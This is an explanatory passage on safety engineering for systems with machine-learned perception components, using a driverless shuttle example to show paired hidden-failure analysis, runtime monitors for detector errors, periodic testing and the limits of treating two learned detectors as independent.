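Even with independent scenes, the limit applies only to scenes drawn in the same way as those in the test. If 3 of the 3,000 scenes show a crouching worker and the classifier finds all three, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 63 percent on the miss rate for crouching workers. A warehouse where workers crouch more often could therefore have a miss rate far above 1 in 1,000, even with the same classifier. After retraining, the developers have to start the count again, because the new version may miss workers that the old one found.

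## How is the paired analysis done for a system with a learned component?

No practical test can show that a learned component has no weaknesses, so an analyst can assume that it has some and work out what else would have to go wrong for each one to hurt somebody. The steps below apply the US military's instruction on undetectable failures to a system with a learned component.

1. Draw the whole system as a set of items, including the monitors and any people who should step in when something goes wrong.
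2. List the ways the learned component's output can be wrong: missed, invented, misplaced, misclassified, late or overconfident.
3. For each wrong output, write down who or what would notice it, and how fast.
4. Mark the failure as hidden if there is no credible answer.
5. Assume that the hidden failure is already present, then add every other single fault in turn, together with the situation that calls on the backup.
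6. Grade the result by the worst harm it could cause.
7. Remove the dangerous pair, reveal one of its members, or bound the time or the conditions in which the two can coincide.

When drawing the system, the analyst must choose where one item ends and the next begins. Pai treats the program that counts detections of "No Entry" signs as part of the learned component. An earlier analysis of the same warning system put that program in the braking controller and recorded its failure as a failure to track signs. An engineer who read only the earlier worksheet might look for a fault in the controller when the network was missing the signs.

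The list covers outputs rather than parts because a network may have millions of weights, and no one knows what an error in any one of them would do. The Department of Defense has a similar approach for hardware. When analysts can't identify individual items from the drawings, they list each function's outputs and ask how those could go wrong.

Some wrong outputs need finer categories. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) applies FMEA to misread traffic signs and ranks the mistakes by risk. A car that reads a 60 km/h limit as 120 may speed dangerously, whereas one that reads 120 as 60 would mostly inconvenience the drivers behind. Errors in an object's position need a threshold, because every position estimate is slightly wrong. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* suggests counting only very large errors as failures.

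Analysts are most likely to fool themselves when they write down who would notice a failure. Under Nowlan and Heap's conditions for detecting a failure, the observer must be in the right position and have a standard for recognising one. With a moving vehicle, the observer also needs time to act.

### A driverless shuttle

Imagine a driverless shuttle that carries staff around a business park at up to 20 km/h. Four items protect pedestrians from it:

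- a camera detector, a learned component that finds pedestrians so that the shuttle can brake gently for them;
- a monitor, also a learned component, that slows the shuttle to walking pace and alerts the operator when an image looks unlike the training images;
- a radar-triggered brake that makes an emergency stop when something is close ahead;
- a remote operator who supervises several shuttles, sees a shuttle's video only after an alert, and can stop it.

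The analyst's worksheet for the camera detector might look like this.

| Wrong output | Example | Who or what would notice | Hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | No report of a pedestrian in the road | Nobody | Yes |
| Invented | Report of a pedestrian on an empty road | Passengers, as soon as the shuttle brakes | No |
| Misplaced | Pedestrian in the road reported on the pavement | Nobody | Yes |
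| Misclassified | Pedestrian reported as a signpost, so the shuttle doesn't slow | Nobody | Yes |
| Late | Report arrives half a second late | A timer if the computer is slow, nobody if the detector recognises people only at close range | Sometimes |
| Overconfident | High confidence score for a doubtful image | Nobody | Yes |

A missed pedestrian counts as a hidden failure even though the radar brake may stop the shuttle in time. The radar responds to the person in the road and has no information about the camera detector's output. After the emergency stop the shuttle drives on, and nobody learns of the miss unless someone compares the radar and camera records.

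Four items make six pairs. In every row of the next table, a pedestrian has stepped into the road in front of the shuttle, which is when the radar brake is needed. "Detector" means the camera detector has missed this pedestrian. The grades follow the military scale, with "none" for no effect.

| Failed items | Result | Severity | Further failures needed for a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and monitor | Emergency stop by the radar brake | Marginal | Radar brake |
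| Detector and radar brake | Collision | Catastrophic | None |
| Detector and operator | Emergency stop by the radar brake | Marginal | Radar brake |
| Monitor and radar brake | Normal stop | None | Detector |
| Monitor and operator | Normal stop | None | Detector and radar brake |
| Radar brake and operator | Normal stop | None | Detector |

The table grades the emergency stops as marginal because a standing passenger might fall. If fog made the image look unfamiliar, the monitor would already have slowed the shuttle and called the operator. The table leaves out the monitor's help because the military procedure grades a failure by its worst potential consequence, and because people also step into the road in scenes that look ordinary.

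On this evidence the design seems sound. Only one pair causes a collision, and it takes two failures at the same moment.

#### Pedestrians at dusk

Suppose the shuttle's training images include many dusk scenes but hardly any with pedestrians, and the detector misses everyone who steps out at dusk. The monitor raises no alert because the scene as a whole resembles the training images, so the operator isn't watching.

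One of the two failures that seemed necessary for a collision is now present every evening, so a radar fault alone is enough to cause the collision.

| What is already present | What must still happen for a collision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The detector fails, the radar brake fails, and a pedestrian steps out |
| The dusk weakness | The radar brake fails, and a pedestrian steps out at dusk |
| The dusk weakness and a failed radar brake | A pedestrian steps out at dusk |

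An engineer filling in an ordinary worksheet would still grade the radar fault as having no effect, because the worksheet assumes a working detector. Vesely and colleagues describe a scheme that avoids this. Engineers on NERVA, a US project to develop a nuclear rocket engine, divided the milder failures according to what a second fault would do. They put a failure in category IIA if one more fault could make the situation critical, and in IIB if one more could make it catastrophic. A third category, IIC, covered failures whose effect depended on the situation, such as losing all on-site backup power while the outside supply still worked. The shuttle's dusk weakness and the radar fault both belong in IIB, and a manager who saw either entry would know that something needs fixing.

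#### A radar fault that nobody notices

Now suppose the radar has stopped detecting objects without reporting a fault. The shuttle still stops for pedestrians in daylight because the camera detects them, so passengers and staff see nothing wrong. Then someone steps out at dusk and the shuttle hits them. Nothing broke that day, and pedestrians step out at dusk all the time.

Such a design would not pass under US reactor rules, where analysts assume that all identifiable non-detectable failures are present at once. With both the weakness and the blind radar present, the shuttle fails the test before the analyst adds the detectable failure.

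The risk depends on how soon someone discovers the radar fault. Suppose the radar goes blind once in 20,000 operating hours on average, the shuttle runs for 10 hours a day, and someone steps out in front of it at dusk once in 500 operating hours. If a fault appears at a random moment in a test interval of T hours, the chance that such a pedestrian arrives before the next test is

1 − (500/T) × (1 − e^(−T/500))

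| Radar test | Radar faults that end in a collision | One collision per shuttle in about |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year (3,650 hours) | 86% | 6 years |
| Every morning (10 hours) | 1% | 550 years |
| Every lap (15 minutes) | 0.025% | 22,000 years |

If the crew tests the radar once a year, nearly every radar fault ends with the shuttle hitting someone. The crew could test the radar on every lap by fixing a metal post beside the route and having the shuttle raise an alarm if the radar doesn't report it. But this test wouldn't reveal a loose connector between the radar and the brakes. The crew would have to make a real emergency stop to find that, perhaps in the depot each morning.

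#### Dealing with the pair

The company could remove the pair by taking the shuttle out of service at dusk, or by retraining the detector on pictures of pedestrians in poor light. Retraining is less certain to work, since it may introduce new misses.

It could also find the detector's weakness with little effort by reviewing every emergency stop for which the camera detector had reported nothing. Each time the backup radar brake acts, it also tests the detector. If a pedestrian steps out at dusk about every 50 days, a working radar would probably expose the weakness within a few months, as long as someone reads the record.

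*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a way to look for weaknesses earlier, by learning readable rules from a detector's past results that describe the conditions in which it is reliable. An analyst might notice that "dusk" is missing from those conditions before any pedestrian is at risk, but only if the test data included pedestrians at dusk.

If the company can neither remove nor reveal the pair, it can limit the risk by keeping the shuttle to walking pace at dusk. A collision would then be less likely and less severe, but passengers would take longer to get home.

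### Keeping the number of pairs down

Six pairs of items are easy to review, but each item can fail in several ways. The camera detector has six types of wrong output. If the monitor, the radar brake and the operator can each fail in three ways (not acting, acting late and acting unnecessarily), there are 81 pairs of failures in different items.

Grouping the failures by their effect reduces the number of pairs to review. Five of the detector's wrong outputs can leave the shuttle moving when it should stop, and the sixth, detecting a pedestrian who isn't there, makes it stop when it should keep moving. The other items' failures fall into the same two groups. With two groups for each of four items, the analyst has 24 pairs between different items to review, and only six of these combine two failures to stop.

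An analyst shouldn't group different weaknesses together just because they lead to the same output. The detector might miss adults at dusk and small children at any time of day. Both weaknesses lead to missed pedestrians, but the radar may have trouble detecting a small child, while it works as well at dusk as at noon. An analyst who entered both weaknesses on one line could give the radar brake credit for accidents it wouldn't prevent.

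A fault tree reduces the work further. In ordinary-looking scenes, the tree for the top event "the shuttle hits a pedestrian" has one minimal cut set, in which the detector and the radar brake both fail. In unfamiliar-looking scenes, the monitor or the operator must fail as well. Every cut set includes the detector and the radar brake, so for this accident the analyst can skip any pair that omits both. To run the paired analysis on the tree, the analyst marks the detector's failure as certain, which reduces the two-failure cut set to the radar brake's failure alone. Software can repeat this step for each hidden failure in a large system.

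Before such software was common, analysts could do this with a grid, which Vesely and colleagues call a double failure matrix. Each row and column is one way for a component to fail, and each cell contains the grade for that pair. Their example is a fuel system with two parallel pipes and two valves in each. Any of the four valves can stick open or closed, so the matrix has eight rows. The engine gets no fuel if one valve in each pipe sticks closed, and there are four such pairs. With a connecting pipe and valve between the two pipes, only two of those pairs still cut off the fuel, because fuel can cross over to bypass a closed valve.

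Vesely and colleagues consider the grid practical only for relatively simple systems. They also consider it a waste of time to study failures with little effect or a negligible probability. That advice is sensible for known hardware, but an analyst who followed it too early could drop the radar fault because it has no effect by itself.

### What US nuclear regulators found about software

Engineers tried to adapt FMEA to ordinary software long before they had to deal with learned components. In 2008, the NRC's commissioners asked their staff to report on how digital safety systems fail, after the agency's advisers warned that nobody understood this well. For *Research Information Letter 1002*, the staff interviewed specialists in 2010 and read more than 150 documents.

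They found eleven sets of failure modes in use. As a baseline they took the four modes in *Suitability of Fault Modes and Effects Analysis for Regulatory Assurance* (Betancourt, Birla and colleagues, 2011), a joint study with France's nuclear safety institute. Those modes are wrong timing, wrong value, an unwanted function, and interference with another part of the system. They combined all eleven sets into a list of nine modes, which the table applies to the shuttle.

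| The NRC's failure mode | Possible example in the camera detector |
|---|---|
| No output when needed | Missed pedestrian |
| Output when not needed | Invented pedestrian |
| Incorrect value | Misplaced or misclassified pedestrian, or a misleading confidence score |
| Wrong time | Late report |
| Wrong duration | Report ends while the pedestrian is still in the road |
| Intermittent output | Pedestrian reported in some images but not in others |
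| Fluttering output | Label switches rapidly between "pedestrian" and "signpost" |
| Interference | Detector uses computing time that the monitor needs |
| Byzantine (arbitrary) behaviour | Brakes and monitor receive conflicting reports about the same image |

The last five rows go beyond the six wrong outputs in the procedure, so the NRC's list is a useful second check. Interference is especially important because it affects another safeguard. If a crowded scene keeps the detector busy and delays the monitor, the shuttle may lose both protections in the same place.

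The staff did not claim that their list was complete, and several of the experts doubted that anyone could write a complete one for even a moderately complex digital system. The staff also gave up on reconciling the lists of underlying software faults because there were too many. This supports listing a learned component's failures by output, since the outputs are few even when the causes are too many to list.

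The NRC staff also studied six ways of doing FMEA on software, all of which engineers had adapted from hardware. They found no sound technical basis for requiring any of them in a licence application. Their evidence on usefulness was mixed:

- Two engineers applied the method to 24 software modules on two spacecraft and found it tedious but helpful for improving the requirements.
- Korea's atomic energy research institute used it on one small, critical module and found a defect that testing and mathematical proof had missed. The institute didn't claim that the method would work on large systems.
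- Some nuclear plants had unexpected behaviour from digital equipment even after extensive FMEAs.

The staff's conclusion is about whether FMEA can show a regulator that a system is safe enough, so it is weaker evidence against using FMEA to improve a design. Pete Goddard of TRW Automotive, who had developed two of the techniques, told the staff that a software FMEA is meant to show that the rest of the system will catch whatever goes wrong and handle it safely, not to verify the software's quality.

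Pairing the shuttle's detector with its other safeguards has the same purpose. The worksheet can reveal the danger at dusk, but it can't rule out others like it. As the NRC staff noted, Goddard's approach also assumes that the system has a safe state to move to. A shuttle can usually meet this assumption by stopping, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

### A Bayesian network for a line of vehicles

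The shuttle tables treat each item as either working or failed. A Bayesian network allows for degrees of doubt. It is a diagram of linked variables, each with a table that gives its probabilities for every state of the variables that feed into it, which are called its parents. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any combination:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

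Suppose a tenth of the pedestrians who step out in front of the shuttle do so at dusk, the detector misses half of those and 1 in 1,000 of the others, and the radar brake is out of action 1 time in 1,000. Averaged over the day, the chance that both fail for a given pedestrian is about 5 in 100,000. If the shuttle's clock shows that it is dusk, the chance rises to 5 in 10,000. The network can make this update while the shuttle is moving, so the shuttle can slow down in time.

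Arshadizadeh and colleagues built a network like this for a simulated platoon, in which automated vehicles follow a human-driven lead vehicle. A learned classifier reads speed-limit signs. A monitor called SafeML compares the colours in each image with those in the training images of the sign the classifier reported, and flags the image if the colours differ too much. In one case, it flagged a dark, partly hidden 70 km/h sign that the classifier had read as 60.

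The network combines the sign, the flag, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle in front and sensor quality. It gives a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the critical state, the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of cruise control. These were the most likely states when the distances and sensors were normal.

| Monitor | Speed compared with the limit as the classifier read it | Likeliest state | Probability |
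|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the image | Below | Critical ML failure | 54% |
| Flags the image | Above | Critical ML failure | 42% |
| No flag | At or below | Fully safe | 42% |
| No flag | Above | Elevated risk | 32% |

Arshadizadeh and colleagues also ran the network without the monitor, and the probabilities were the same as in the two "no flag" rows. Their comparison therefore also serves as a paired analysis of a misread sign and a failed monitor. If the classifier reads 60 as 120 and the monitor raises no flag, a vehicle travelling at 90 is rated "fully safe". A network with a variable for monitor failure could account for this, but someone would have to supply the probability of that failure.

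The results cover only ten cases with the monitor, mostly misread signs chosen for the purpose, so they don't show how often the monitor would be right on an ordinary road. The monitor flagged eight of them, but two of those flags were false alarms on signs the classifier had read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues describe the two cases without a flag as mistakes that the monitor missed, but their data list both signs as correctly read.

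### Accidents in which nothing fails

Some safety engineers reject the starting point of all these methods. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is based on the view that accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. The NRC staff agreed that unintended interactions in digital reactor systems can degrade safety even when no component has failed.

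The shuttle could hit a child even if the operator's override and the radar brake both work as designed. Suppose the monitor flags reflections on a wet road as unfamiliar, slows the shuttle and alerts the operator, who stops it to check. The video is a second old and shows a clear road, but a child has stepped in front of the shuttle during that second. The operator presses "proceed", which overrides the camera detector for the first three metres so that the shuttle can get past a pedestrian the detector has falsely reported. The radar brake ignores objects at very low speed so that the shuttle can pull away from a stop with a post nearby, so it does not brake for the child.

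An FMEA has no row for this accident because no item failed. In STPA, analysts start with the harm they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who and what controls the shuttle. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. "Proceed" is dangerous when someone is in front of the shuttle. The analysts then ask why the operator might press it anyway, and find the delay in the video. They also ask why nothing else would stop the shuttle, and find the two overrides.

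Khlaaf makes a related objection to studying parts one at a time, and for AI systems recommends building on a broader framework such as the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, also find FMEA poorly suited to accidents that arise from unforeseen interactions. They prefer a method that simulates how a fault spreads between functions, though they note it doesn't rank the risks. They also say FMEA doesn't cover the effects of multiple failures, which is true of the ordinary table but not of one that follows the military instruction on undetectable failures.

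The objection is correct about the "proceed" accident, which pairing failures wouldn't have found, but it has less force against the analysis of the dusk weakness. A detector that finds 99 percent of pedestrians in a test may meet its specification and still miss everyone at dusk. An analyst who counts only departures from the specification would find no failure. The paired analysis includes the weakness because its standard for failure is what users require of the detector.

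An STPA analyst would probably list a blind radar among the reasons why the shuttle might not brake. But unlike the paired analysis, STPA doesn't provide an estimate of how long the radar may have been blind, or require the analyst to count how many safeguards remain once the detector has missed someone.

The two methods work best in sequence. STPA shows that the video link and the "proceed" button belong in the drawing of the system, although neither was among the original four items. After finding the danger, the designers might allow "proceed" to work only when the operator's picture is less than a fifth of a second old. The shuttle then needs a program to check the picture's age. If a mistake makes that program accept every picture, nobody will notice while the video link is fast. The analyst can enter the faulty check as a hidden failure and pair it with a slow link. Together, they bring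 back the accident the check was meant to prevent.

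## Can monitors and tests reveal silent faults?

Monitors and tests can reveal many silent faults, but each responds to one kind of evidence and misses any fault that doesn't produce it. A high detection rate in an experiment may therefore not predict the rate in service well.

Yang and Wang report one of the highest published detection rates for silent failures. Their simulated pedestrian detector failed without warning in 31 of 100 difficult runs, and their monitor, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), raised an alarm in 29 of those 31, or 93.5 percent.

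### A monitor that checks a written rule

To use FAME, engineers write each safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how quantities may change over time. For example, they could write the requirement that a car must brake within a tenth of a second of detecting a hazard as

G(hazard detected → F[0, 0.1 s] brakes applied)

Here G means "always" and F means "at some moment in this interval". Software turns the rule into a small program that checks it continuously while the car drives.

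In the experiment, the rule required a minimum confidence from the detector for pedestrians within 30 metres. In one run, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian and the confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, which set off the alarm. In the low-sun run, the alarm sounded because the detector stopped reporting a pedestrian who was still in the area and whom the monitor had been tracking.

FAME missed the two runs in which the detector mistook the pedestrian for something else, such as a statue, because the rule covers only objects classified as pedestrians. It would miss the shuttle's dusk weakness too, because the rule catches only pedestrians who disappear from the detector's reports after first appearing in them. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a real pedestrian must not be labelled a statue. But a monitor can check that rule only if it knows which objects are real pedestrians,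 which is what the detector got wrong.

The 93.5 percent also comes from only 31 runs, 29 of them successes, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 79 to 99 percent. Yang and Wang counted the detector's failures with essentially the same rule that the monitor checks, so both the count and the monitor could have missed a danger that the rule doesn't cover. They report no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs but give no figure for the difficult runs, where rain and glare would make false alarms more likely.

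### Confidence scores and unfamiliar images

The simplest monitor rejects any output whose confidence score is below a threshold. This catches errors that have low scores. It can't catch the error when the detector misses an object completely because, as *TRIM* (2026) points out, there may be no candidate detection to score.

Monitors can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. They tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that let through 95 percent of familiar images. On average, the thresholds also let through more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

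Other monitors compare the signals inside the network with those that the training images produced. They have a similar problem, because a network learns only the features it needs for its own task. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal signals to pick out pictures of dogs. The AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one, was 54 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

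Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting wrong outputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tests 21 detectors of unfamiliar inputs on 56 versions of one image classifier. One detector, GRAM, checks whether a network's internal signals vary together as they did in training. It separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of about 90 percent, but its AUROC was only 50 percent when the task was to find the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. A plain confidence score reached 85 percent on that second task.

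*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports a similar result for people whom a detector missed in everyday photographs. GRAM and two other methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs scored between 52 and 54 percent. The paper's own monitor scored 93 percent, because it was trained on labelled examples of the detector's misses. It converts the detector's internal signals and the output of a large general-purpose vision model into two lists of 64 numbers, and raises a warning when the two lists point in different directions.

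They set the threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate and kept it for every test.

| Photographs | People found, all images | People found, images the monitor accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow or fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar types, including sketches and bad weather | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The monitor removed more than half of the misses in everyday scenes but less than a sixth in bad weather, where a driverless vehicle would need it most. The last two rows contradict Zimmermann and colleagues' conclusion that it reaches 85 percent on both familiar and new kinds of image. Training on past misses evidently helps mainly with misses of the same kind.

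### Better than rejecting images at random?

Any monitor can catch more errors by rejecting more images, so its detection rate means little without the share of images it rejects. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for a network that locates the runway in pictures taken during landing. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training, where even a moderately misplaced outline counted as an error.

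They fitted three monitors:

- One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits for a normal approach.
- One measured four properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and rejected extreme values.
- One compared the network's internal signals with those from its correct detections in training.

The percentages below follow from their results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
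|---|---|---|
| Approach limits | 21% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% |
| Internal signals | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 41% | 48% |

The three monitors together did only slightly better than chance, since a device that rejected 41 percent of the images at random would catch 41 percent of the errors. The network was still wrong on 17.7 percent of the images they accepted. The internal signals were the most informative, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection. Rejecting an image from outside the approach limits may be right even if the network finds the runway, because the designers never meant the network to work there.

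### Comparing live images with training images

For SafeML, the monitor in their platoon study, Arshadizadeh and colleagues measure the difference between the live and training colours with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change in pixel values that would turn one set of colours into the other. For one colour channel, with F(x) and G(x) as the shares of pixels at or below brightness x, it is

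W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

If every pixel becomes 30 levels darker, the distance W is 30. SafeML then draws random samples to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance at least that large. It flags the image if the estimate is 1 percent or less for at least one color channel (red, green or blue).

This method suits the warehouse with dimmer lamps, because the whole image changes. It is poorly suited to the crouching worker, because crouching instead of standing changes few of the colours. The distance depends only on how many pixels have each value, not on where they are, so shuffling all the pixels in a photograph wouldn't change it.

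If the test works as intended, the 1 percent limit will also cause it to flag between 1 and 3 in 100 normal images, depending on how closely the three colours vary together. A camera running at 30 frames a second would then set off a false alarm every one to three seconds. Engineers could require several flags in a row before the vehicle reacts, but a brief fault might then pass unnoticed.

### Physical rules and second sensors

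A monitor can use a physical rule to detect impossible outputs without any training data. For a power grid run by a learned controller, Yang and Wang suggest checking that the energy leaving a point never exceeds the energy entering it, after allowing for storage. For a robot arm guided by a camera, the monitor could check that the planned path never enters a zone reserved for people. They haven't tested either rule, but both are easy to understand and don't depend on how the component was trained.

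Such rules can't expose an output that is possible but wrong. A warehouse aisle can be clear, so the rules would accept "clear" even for an aisle with a worker crouching in it. To detect the worker, the truck needs another source of information, such as its laser scanner.

Comparing two sensors reveals a fault when they disagree about something both should detect, as the shuttle's radar and camera would about a pedestrian at dusk. As with the misaligned lidar, the comparison doesn't show which sensor is at fault, and it reveals nothing when both miss the same person. Dario and colleagues note that many vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. For those tasks, the second source is another learned component, which may make the same errors as the first.

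### The counterpart of a proof test

Crews test a standby pump by starting it. They can test a learned component by replaying a stored set of images with known correct labels and comparing its outputs with those it gave at delivery.

If nothing has changed, the replay gives the same result every time. Any difference is therefore strong evidence of a fault, such as damaged weights, a faulty processor, or an unannounced change by a supplier. The test needs few resources and can run every night.

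Replaying the same test set again doesn't help find standing weaknesses. If the set contains no pedestrians at dusk, no number of replays will show how the system handles them. The replay also bypasses the camera, so it can't reveal a dirty lens.

| Test | Silent faults it can reveal | Silent faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored images | Damaged weights, some processor faults, unannounced updates | Weaknesses outside the stored set, camera faults |
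| Known object placed in front of the camera | Dirty or misaligned lens, broken connection | Weaknesses for other objects and other light |
| Newly labelled images from the site | Weaknesses that the site often triggers, loss of accuracy over time | Rare cases |

After an update, the crew should compare the answers image by image and not just the averages.

### How long a loss of accuracy goes unnoticed

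Only the last test in the table can reveal that the world has changed while the component has not, and it is slow because people have to label the images. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten such methods on 29 sets of altered or unfamiliar data, using 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some changes, such as artificial corruption of the images, but weren't reliable across complex real-world changes.

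Suppose new safety vests double the share of workers that the forklift's classifier misses, from 1 to 2 percent. With about 800 labelled images of workers, the staff have an 80 percent chance of noticing the change, if they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If they run this check every T weeks and each check notices the problem with probability d, the problem goes unnoticed for an average of

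T/2 + T × (1 − d)/d

The first term is the wait until the next check, and the second is the added delay when checks miss the change. This average is the exposure time, as it was for the rusted shaft.

| Check | Average delay | Extra missed workers |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 5 days | 8 |
| Every quarter | 10 weeks | 100 |

The last column assumes that the truck meets 200 workers a day, five days a week. Each miss is harmless as long as the laser scanner stops the truck, so safety depends on the scanner alone throughout the delay. Weekly checks need 13 times as much labelling, though. If d is zero because no sample ever includes the weakness, the delay lasts for the truck's whole working life.

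### Coverage of faults that nobody injected

To measure a monitor's coverage, engineers usually inject faults, for example by adding noise or fog to good images, and count how many of the resulting errors the monitor catches. Dario and colleagues used five kinds of damage at three strengths. Their results for two of the monitors show how much measured coverage depends on the choice of fault.

| Damage to the image | Errors caught by image properties | Errors caught by internal signals |
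|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 100% | 12% |
| Strong noise | 100% | 6% |
| Mild fog | 37% | 21% |
| Strong fog | 96% | 27% |
| Medium frosted blur | 16% | 16% |

The image-property monitor had perfect coverage on noisy images but only 16 percent on images with medium frosted blur, slightly worse than rejecting the same number of images at random. An engineer who injected only one of these faults would therefore misjudge the monitor. Even the perfect score is misleading, because the monitor rejected nearly every noisy image, including those the network had handled correctly. The internal-signal monitor, the best on undamaged images, caught very few of the errors that noise caused.

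A monitor may also learn to recognise the injected faults rather than faults in general. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to tell keyboards from porcupines, with a third category for anything else, using pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples. The third category worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice. In tests for self-driving cars, researchers sometimes paste strange objects into ordinary street scenes. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that a model may then learn the artificial look of the pasted objects instead of how to recognise real ones.

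Benchmark scoring can also hide the worst failures. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), the usual benchmark for finding unknown objects doesn't penalise a detector for missing them. A detector might lose marks for labelling a fallen ladder a bicycle, but not for failing to detect it.

All of these problems arise because coverage is an average over kinds of fault. If a share w of the failures is of one kind, and the monitor catches a fraction c of that kind, then

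overall coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

In Yang and Wang's difficult runs, FAME missed both failures in which the detector labeled a pedestrian as something else and caught the other 29, for an overall coverage of 93.5 percent. If half of the failures at another site were mislabeled pedestrians, the same monitor would catch only about half of all failures there. An analyst should therefore enter a separate monitor coverage for each known weakness, such as zero for the shuttle's detector at dusk.

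### When the monitor fails

A monitor can fail silently, just as the standby pump's alarm can, so the analyst has to list it in the FMEA as an item with its own failures. The rows for the shuttle's monitor might look like this:

| Failure | Possible cause | Who or what would notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no signal | Program has crashed | Nobody, if silence counts as approval | Slow down whenever the signal is missing |
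| Keeps repeating "normal" | Image feed to the monitor has frozen | Nobody | Number the images and reject old results |
| Never flags unfamiliar images | Threshold wrong, or set for an earlier detector | Nobody | Feed it images that should raise a warning |
| Flags everything | Threshold too strict | Operator | Reset the threshold |

The third row is easy to overlook after an update. Krumpl and colleagues found that no single method of detecting unfamiliar images was best for all 56 versions of their classifier, although the versions shared the same structure and differed only in training. Some training methods improved the classifier's accuracy but made unfamiliar images harder to detect. Retraining the shuttle's detector could therefore improve its average score but weaken its monitor, so the crew should test the two together after every update.

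Regular fault injection is useful even though it can't establish coverage of unknown faults. Suppose the monitor stops working once in 10,000 operating hours and the shuttle runs for 10 hours a day. If the crew tests the monitor once a year, it will be out of action about 16 percent of the time. If they feed it a few unfamiliar images every morning and check that the operator receives the alert, the figure falls to 0.05 percent.

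The test equipment can fail too, and so can anything that checks it. In principle this series has no end, but in practice engineers can stop at a device with so few ways to fail that they can list and test them all. For the shuttle, this could be a timer that cuts power to the motor unless it receives a fresh "normal" signal every tenth of a second. The crew can test it each morning by withholding the signal and checking that the motor stops.

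The timer works because its default is the safe state. Zimmermann and colleagues apply the same principle to a learned monitor and argue that it should give a warning by default when its input is random. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost never point in nearly the same direction, so their monitor would raise the alarm if its calculations turned into noise. This default wouldn't catch a frozen monitor that kept repeating its last good score, so the image numbers in the second row are still necessary.

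Simple monitors are easier to run and inspect, but they can miss many errors. FAME uses less than 0.1 percent of the processor time that the pedestrian detector needs, and engineers can read its rules. Dario and colleagues note that rule-based checks of operating conditions can also be verified and certified, but their check of approach limits detected errors hardly better than chance. The monitor that was best at predicting missed people contains large trained networks, so it can have persistent weaknesses of its own. A sensible design would use the learned monitor for the faults that only it can detect and a simple timer to check that the monitor is still running, though the timer can't check whether the monitor's judgements are correct.

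### What false alarms cost

Fail-safe defaults and strict thresholds both lead to more false alarms. Yang and Wang warn that an unnecessary alarm may itself cause a hazard, such as sudden braking on a clear motorway. FAME's false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent, or about seven a day for a fleet making 200 trips a day. Dario and colleagues report that their three monitors wrongly rejected 31 percent of all the landing images, and conclude that such systems aren't yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

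Because errors are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector is wrong on 1 image in 10,000, and its monitor catches 90 percent of the errors but also flags 1 in 100 of the images the detector gets right. A million images will then produce about 90 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 110 is real.

An operator who receives such alarms all day will soon stop taking them seriously, and a manager may loosen the threshold to keep the shuttles running. The monitor then still sends its "normal" signal, so the timer detects no fault, but images that should raise a warning no longer do. The morning test would reveal the change if the crew used images close to the original threshold as well as a few that any monitor would flag.

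## Can two learned components be counted as independent?

Engineers shouldn't count two learned components as independent until someone has measured how often they go wrong together. Adding a second detector to catch people the first one misses gives little extra protection if both miss the same people.

### What independence is worth

Suppose the shuttle has two camera detectors, A and B, and brakes if either one reports a pedestrian. Each misses 1 percent of pedestrians. The chance that both miss the same person is

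P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

Detectors A and B each miss 1 percent of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian in 1 case out of 10,000. If B misses 30 percent of the pedestrians A misses, this happens in 3 cases out of 1,000, which is 30 times as often.

| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Both miss | Fewer misses than with A alone |
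|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 5% | 5 in 10,000 | 20 times |
| 30% | 3 in 1,000 | 3.3 times |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | No change |

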